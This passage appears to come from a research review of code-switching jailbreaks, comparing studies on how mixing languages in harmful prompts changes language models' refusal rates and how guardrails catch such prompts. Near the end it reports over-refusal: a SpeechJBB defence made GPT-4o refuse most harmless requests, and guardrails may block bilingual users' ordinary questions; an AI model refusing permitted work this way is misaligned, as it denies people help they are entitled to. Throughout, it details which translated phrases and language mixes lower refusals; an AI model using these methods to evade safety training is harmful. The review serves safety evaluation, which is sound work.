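Suppose "bread" is the most influential word in the English shopping question from earlier, and its translation ranks fourth in the mixed version. Its drift is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A word that falls from tenth to thirteenth also moves three places, but its drift is only about 0.02. The measure therefore mostly reflects changes among the few most influential words.

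When the English prompt drew a safe answer and the mixed version drew a harmful one, words with harmful meanings tended to lose influence. When both answers were safe, or both were harmful, the ranking of words by influence changed little. This is a correlation, since the researchers grouped the prompts by outcome and then looked for differences, mostly in word clouds without average drift figures. The loss of influence could cause the unsafe answer or just accompany it, because a model composing a different answer will draw on different words.

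They also ran a test that changes the prompts. Starting from English questions, they translated either the most toxic words or fairly neutral ones, and asked the Mistral model for a mixed-language answer:

- With one toxic word translated into Bengali, the attack success rate was 28%, compared with 64% for a fully mixed Bengali prompt. With two it was 18%.
- In Spanish, the corresponding rates were 51% and 39%, compared with 76% for full mixing.
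- With neutral words translated, the average across languages was 64% to 65%, compared with 72% for full mixing.

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the context around harmful words matters more than the words themselves. The test shows that the choice of words to translate affects the outcome, but it doesn't show that saliency drift is the reason, because nobody changed a word's influence while keeping the prompt the same. If anything, the result counts against the drift explanation, since translating the toxic words should be the surest way to reduce their influence, yet it produced fewer unsafe answers than translating neutral words.

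The experiment also lacks a control that keeps the question entirely in English but asks for a mixed-language answer. Translating a single neutral word seems to raise Mistral's rate from about 18% to about 64%, which is a surprisingly big effect for one word, and the request for a mixed-language answer may cause much of it.

### The request or the harmful content?

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, more systematically compared a prompt's request phrase, which states what the assistant should produce, with the phrase that describes the harmful content. In a harmless example, "Write a recipe for baking rye bread" could become "Escribe una receta for baking rye bread" or "Write a recipe for hornear pan de centeno". Each phrase could be in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gives nine versions, and the connecting words stayed in English.

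The researchers used Google's translation service and inserted the translations mechanically, so no language model could reword a request or drop part of it, as GPT-4o sometimes did in CSRT. Of 300 harmful requests, 190 passed the checks in all nine versions.

The table shows the refusal rate when only the request phrase is translated, minus the rate when only the harmful content is translated. Differences are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

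| Model | Refusal rate, all English | Difference in Spanish | Difference in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | +5.3 (1.6 to 9.1) | +5.3 (1.1 to 9.5) |
| DeepSeek | 97.4% | +5.3 (1.6 to 8.9) | −0.5 (−2.6 to 1.6) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5% | +0.5 (0.0 to 1.6) | +1.6 (−0.5 to 4.2) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4% | +13.7 (8.4 to 18.9) | +2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) |

A positive number means that the model refused less often when the harmful content was the translated part. The main experiment tested Gemini and DeepSeek. The three 5.3-point differences narrowly miss significance after a correction for multiple comparisons, which make chance findings more likely (corrected *p* = 0.065, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Mistral's 13.7-point difference in Spanish remains clearly significant after correction, and it was 12.1 points when scored by a second judge model. But Zhou and colleagues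 added Mistral and GPT-5.4-mini after seeing the first results, so this finding needs a fresh test.

The same experiment gives stronger statistical evidence when the results are averaged over the three possible languages of the request phrase. On average, translating the harmful content into Chinese lowered Gemini's refusal rate by 8.3 percentage points, while translating it into Spanish lowered Gemini's rate by 6.7 points and DeepSeek's by 6.3. All three results remained statistically significant after correction. Translating the request phrase had no detectable effect in either model.

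Poor comprehension probably doesn't account for Gemini's differences. When the researchers kept only the prompts in which Gemini correctly recovered both phrases, the differences were 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese, close to the original 5.3.

The amount of translated text is a more serious problem. In Chinese, the harmful content averaged 14.3 characters and the request phrase 5.3, so a model might be responding to how much text is foreign rather than which part. DeepSeek's Chinese result shows that more foreign text doesn't always reduce refusals, but separating the two effects would require comparing phrases of equal length.

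### Does mixing hide the keywords?

A simpler explanation is that mixing languages hides the words that would trigger a refusal. Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, attribute the weakness that CSRT exposes to "lexical dilution", which they believe weakens keyword-based defences. Their paper is a survey and offers no test of this claim.

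The Spanish results for Mistral Small 4 fit this idea. Under the second judge, the model refused 88.9% of the requests when they were entirely in English. It refused nearly as many, 88.4%, when only the request phrase was in Spanish, but 76.3% when only the harmful content was in Spanish.

The neutral-word test by Banerjee and colleagues suggests the opposite, because an older Mistral model gave unsafe answers about 64% of the time when the most toxic words were still in English. Repeating the test without asking for a mixed-language answer would show whether the results really conflict.

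Even if hiding English keywords helps an attack, it can't explain why mixing languages would work better than ordinary translation. Translating a whole request into Javanese hides every English keyword, while a CSRT query often leaves some in place.

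## Does the effect hold for newer models and for everyday language mixing?

*Multilingual Blending* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2024), posted a month after the first version of Yoo and colleagues' paper, reported a similar weakness in the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Song's team chose 120 explicitly harmful questions from MultiJail and two other collections and translated each word separately into a language picked at random from a small set, usually of four. They translated each mixture back into English and kept it only if an automatic measure of similarity in meaning scored it above 0.9 out of 1. Yoo and colleagues reported no such check, so lost meaning is less likely to explain the results of *Multilingual Blending* than theirs.

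In English, GPT-3.5 answered 1.67% of the questions unsafely and GPT-4o answered none. When the questions mixed languages, the rates peaked at 67.23% for GPT-3.5 (Vietnamese, Finnish, Korean and Hebrew) and 40.34% for GPT-4o (Thai, Danish, Hungarian and Arabic). These are the highest results from more than 50 language combinations, so the typical effect is smaller. GPT-4o's average was about 22%.

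The rates aren't comparable with CSRT's, because Song and colleagues also told the models to answer in the same mixture of languages. Their judge was different too. They used Perspective API, a tool that scores how toxic a text is, and it could pass dangerous instructions written in a calm tone. But they also tested the question and the answer separately, with three language combinations:

| Question | Answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
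|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 1.67% | 0% |
| English | Mixed | 21.01% to 24.58% | 0% |
| Mixed | English | 33.70% to 38.98% | 10.00% to 15.97% |
| Mixed | Mixed | 49.50% to 57.46% | 27.12% to 31.09% |

A mixed question with an English answer most closely matches CSRT, since models mostly answered CSRT's queries in English. GPT-4o's increase of 10 to 16 points is similar to its 12.4-point increase on CSRT, although the questions, the mixing method and the judge all differed. This is good evidence that the original result wasn't specific to one dataset.

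Asking GPT-3.5 for a mixed-language answer to a plain English question was enough to raise the rate by about 20 points, so the same request may explain part of the large increases that Banerjee and colleagues reported.

### Four languages or ten?

Song and colleagues conclude that mixtures of about four languages work best, while Yoo and colleagues found the highest rates with ten. The evidence for four is weak. Song and colleagues started with three pairs of languages and added one language at a time, up to six. The rate peaked at three, four and five languages in the three series. With 120 questions, a rate of 20% has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

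The choice of languages seems to matter more than their number. With two-language mixtures, GPT-4o's rate was 4.17% for English and Chinese, 12.50% for Dutch and French, and 23.08% for Vietnamese and Thai. Rates were 8% to 18% for mixtures within one language family, such as Dutch, German and English, and 27% to 31% for mixtures across families.

Scarcer languages also drew more unsafe answers, as in CSRT. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers averaged 16.7% on three high-resource combinations and 29.4% on three that Song and colleagues class as extremely low-resource. They clearly mislabel some languages, putting Luxembourgish in the high-resource group and Swedish in the extremely low-resource one. But the combination of Nepali, Urdu, Kurdish and Punjabi, which really are scarce online, had the highest rate of the six at 34.17%, so the trend probably doesn't depend on these mistakes.

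### Do people really mix languages like this?

In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo and colleagues describe code-switching as "a normal, natural product of multilingual language use" and note that many people mix English with Mandarin, Vietnamese or Indonesian. In their tests, even queries that mixed only two languages drew more unsafe answers than single-language ones. They conclude that ordinary users could easily get harmful answers just by writing the way they normally do.

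One obvious objection to CSRT is that nobody talks in ten languages at once. Bilingual people normally mix two languages, and one of them, the matrix language, supplies the grammar. A random sequence of words from ten languages has no such structure. For example, a Swahili speaker might say "Nataka kubook ticket ya Nairobi kesho" ("I want to book a ticket to Nairobi tomorrow"), in which the English verb "book" takes the Swahili prefix *ku-*.

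The two-language result doesn't fully answer this objection. It covers all 45 pairs of CSRT's ten languages, only nine of which include English. The other 36 include combinations such as Bengali and Javanese, which very few people mix. GPT-4o wrote the sentences, and Yoo and colleagues did not report asking bilingual speakers whether they sounded natural.

For English and Chinese, a more familiar pair, Song and colleagues' results depend heavily on the model. GPT-4o answered 4.17% of the mixed questions unsafely, compared with 3.33% in Chinese alone, a difference of one question out of 120. For GPT-3.5, the rate rose from 2.50% in Chinese to 30.00% in the mixed questions. Even these questions mixed the languages randomly, word by word, so they are a poor guide to how bilingual people write.

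This objection matters little for deliberate misuse, because anyone can ask a language model to produce a ten-language sentence and an attacker doesn't care whether it sounds natural. But it does weaken the claim that everyday bilingual writing puts ordinary users at risk. Testing that claim requires sentences that bilingual speakers would accept as their own.

### English mixed with African languages

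*TukaBench* is the best test so far of natural two-language mixing. Its researchers collected 343 harmful prompts that people in Nigeria wrote in English, and native speakers adapted translations of them to local places and institutions. A language model then produced mixed versions, guided by examples from native speakers. For each language, one bilingual person rewrote any version that sounded unnatural. The researchers also checked samples from each batch to see whether mixing had changed the request.

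The judge model, GPT-4.1, labelled each response as either unsafe, refused or deflected. Unlike in CSRT, a response could not count as both a refusal and an attack success. The table shows the attack success rates for the six models in the main comparison, averaged over the African languages where relevant.

| Model | English | African language alone | African language mixed with English |
|---|---|---|---|
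| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 26.0% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.3% | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 16.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 21.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.8% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 22.2% | 19.8% | 18.9% |

Mixing English into the African-language prompts lowered the average attack success rate for all six models, by 0.9 to 7.9 points. Deflections also fell. The models therefore understood more of the prompts and refused more often as a result. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the most, with its refusal rate rising from 41% to 64%.

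The three falls of 0.9 points, for Grok, Claude Opus and DeepSeek, are small enough to be chance. DeepSeek's fall also depends on isiXhosa, and without that language its rate rises by 0.7 points. According to the paper, the researchers had no time to check the mixed isiXhosa prompts and left them out, yet the results table includes the language. Natural mixing seems to have made little difference to most of these models and to have made Haiku considerably safer.

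The comparison with English needs more caution because the way the prompts were selected raised the English rates. The researchers had already removed English prompts that GPT-5.2 trivially refused, leaving those whose English wording was hardest to refuse. On 100 English prompts from JailbreakBench, an existing test set that had not gone through this filter, GPT-5.2's rate was only 1%. On the filtered prompts, its rate was 9.3% in English and 10.1% in mixed form. GPT-4o's two rates were nearly the same, and the other four models had lower rates on the mixed prompts than on the English ones, whereas in CSRT the average rate doubled with mixed prompts.

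Natural mixing could therefore increase risk relative to English by more than the table suggests. The comparison between African-language and mixed prompts is fairer, because both come from the same filtered set and the filter used neither.

An appendix gives results for 12 models, with isiXhosa excluded. Eight models had lower attack success rates on the mixed prompts than on the African-language ones, and three had rates less than one percentage point higher. Gemini 3.1's rate was 24.1 points higher on the mixed prompts, at 26.8%, and its deflection rate was 50.9 points lower.

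Better comprehension could explain Gemini's change, but something may have gone wrong in the test. Gemini 3.1 deflected about half of the prompts in Swahili alone, compared with about 10% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a newer model is unlikely to understand Swahili so much worse. The judge's instructions also counted incomplete answers as deflections, so answers that were cut short may have produced the high figure, though this is a guess and the result needs repeating. Gemma 4's figures also look odd, because its average fell only due to a 0% rate in mixed Swahili, compared with 19% to 26% in the other five languages.

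The judge is another source of uncertainty. Three native speakers per language labelled responses from five models to the same 50 prompts, and the researchers compared GPT-4.1's label with the majority view:

| Language | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% |
| Hausa | 69.5% |
| Chichewa | 66.1% |
| Yoruba | 60.6% |
| Igbo | 57.8% |
| Amharic | 57.0% |

Two newer judge models did only slightly better on average. With this much disagreement, differences of one or two points between conditions mean very little. All the labelled responses were answers to single-language prompts, so the judge's accuracy on answers to mixed-language prompts is unknown. If it missed more unsafe answers in the African languages than in mixed text, the true benefit of adding English would be larger than the measured one. If it missed more in the mixed text, the benefit could disappear.

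These results don't show whether CSRT's original effect persists in newer models, because *TukaBench* changes both the models and the kind of mixing. None of the follow-up studies discussed here ran the ten-language queries on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 or anything newer. GPT-4o was tested on both sets of prompts, so its results offer a partial answer. It answered CSRT's mixed queries unsafely about twice as often as the English ones, but on *TukaBench* its rates of unsafe answers to English and mixed prompts were almost equal. Some of that difference must come from the prompts rather than from progress in the models, though the filtering makes it hard to say how much.

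### Spoken mixtures

People code-switch more freely in speech than in writing, so voice assistants may receive mixed language more often than chatbots do. *SpeechJBB* tests nine models that accept spoken input. The researchers translated JailbreakBench's 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from English into French, German, Italian and Spanish. GPT-4o then mixed each pair of languages by replacing 40% to 60% of the words. When a pair included English, the sentences followed the other language's grammar. Native speakers checked the sentences, and a text-to-speech program read them aloud.

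| Spoken request | Unsafe | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 16.39% | 81.54% | 2.00% |
| English and another language | 17.01% | 79.32% | 3.67% |
| Two languages other than English | 20.92% | 69.76% | 9.28% |

Mixing with English raised the average unsafe rate by only 0.6 points, and three of the nine models became slightly or clearly safer. The researchers' claim that code-switching "consistently degrades safety performance across all models" is too strong for these mixtures. Their significance test instead compared single-language requests with requests mixing two languages other than English, which the models refused less often (*p* = 0.012).

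Even for pairs without English, the average may overstate the effect of mixing. The single-language average includes English, which usually had the lowest unsafe rate, but these pairs don't. A fairer baseline would be the average of the other four languages. If English's rate was between zero and the five-language average, that baseline is between 16.39% and 20.49% (5 × 16.39 ÷ 4). Mixing would then raise the unsafe rate by 0.4 to 4.5 points.

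The models differed widely around that small average. GPT-4o's unsafe rate rose from 6.80% for single languages to 16.83% for pairs without English. Even if it gave no unsafe answers in English, its average in the other four languages would be only 8.50%, so mixing roughly doubled its rate. By the same calculation, the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3n more than doubled. SALMoNN, an older model, lowered the average because its rate fell from 24.80% to 10.67%.

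Poor comprehension doesn't explain the increases in harmful answers, because it should have made them less common. The models did understand less. The share of harmless requests they answered fell from 70.9% for single languages to 55.7% for pairs without English, and deflections rose from 4.6% to 16.7%.

The judge's labels were least reliable for the same pairs. Two human annotators agreed with the judge on 92.2% of sampled responses to mixtures with English, but on only 76.7% of those to pairs without English. Most disagreements were about whether a response was unsafe or just a deflection, so the fall in refusals is more certain than the exact rise in unsafe answers. The test also used clear, computer-generated speech, without the hesitations and background noise of real conversation.

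The written and spoken tests both suggest that mixing languages is less of a problem when one of them is English. Neither supports the idea that bilingual speakers routinely get past safety training by talking normally. Mixing can still have small effects when English is included, as Zhou and colleagues found with partly translated prompts.

### Can a guardrail catch mixed prompts?

Besides relying on a model's own refusals, developers can add a guardrail that detects and blocks harmful prompts before they reach the model. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists code-switching among the inputs that can weaken such detectors.

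In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) built a guardrail for this problem. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write a short explanation before labelling a prompt safe or unsafe. The training data included English, Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian. In later stages, they added prompts with local slang and cultural references, in order of difficulty, and rewarded the model for correct labels.

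Yang and colleagues tested it on code-switching by adapting the CSRT method to MultiJail's prompts, but they mixed English with only one other language because they considered that more realistic. The table compares six guardrails by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe prompts that the guardrail flags).

| Guardrail | English | Average over single languages | English mixed with another language |
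|---|---|---|---|
| DuoGuard | 90.62 | 51.90 | 71.22 |
| GuardReasoner | 95.35 | 85.09 | 92.95 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.68 | 77.08 | 77.12 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.69 | 36.03 | 45.59 |
| WildGuard | 95.17 | 62.79 | 81.83 |
| MrGuard | 98.22 | 96.50 | 96.68 |

Every guardrail did worse on the mixed prompts than on the English ones, but at least as well as its average over single languages, English included. As in *TukaBench*, English words seem to make a prompt easier to recognise as harmful. The Sandwich Attack, which surrounds a harmful request with harmless questions, was much harder to detect. Llama Guard 3's score fell to 8.65 when Yang and colleagues used Vietnamese questions.

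F1 makes the losses look smaller than they are. Every MultiJail prompt counts as unsafe, so a guardrail can't wrongly flag a safe one and its precision is always 100%. That allows a rough conversion to recall:

recall = F1 / (2 − F1), with F1 written as a fraction.

By this formula, MrGuard caught about 96.5% of the harmful English prompts and 93.6% of the mixed ones. Its F1 score fell by only 1.5 points, but the share of harmful prompts it missed nearly doubled, from 3.5% to 6.4%. The share WildGuard caught fell from about 91% to 69%. MrGuard is clearly the best of the six, and its result shows that a fairly small guardrail can catch most two-language versions of known harmful requests. Yang and colleagues did not test it on ten-language queries.

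They also did not measure false alarms on harmless mixed-language prompts. A guardrail that blocked everything would score 100 on this test. MrGuard did well on other benchmarks that include safe prompts, so it doesn't block everything, but those prompts were not code-switched. False alarms would mostly affect bilingual people asking ordinary questions. Dan and colleagues raise a related concern that efforts to remove toxic language can suppress legitimate dialects.

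In *SpeechJBB*, a simpler defence made models refuse many more harmless requests. The researchers instructed the models to turn unclear speech into a coherent English request and confirm its intent before answering. Across single-language and mixed speech, GPT-4o's refusal rate on harmful requests rose by only 1.6 percentage points, to 88.2%, while its refusal rate on harmless requests rose by 78.5 points, to 89.3%. Gemma 4 did better, but its refusal rate still rose more on harmless requests (28.6 points) than on harmful ones (22.6 points).
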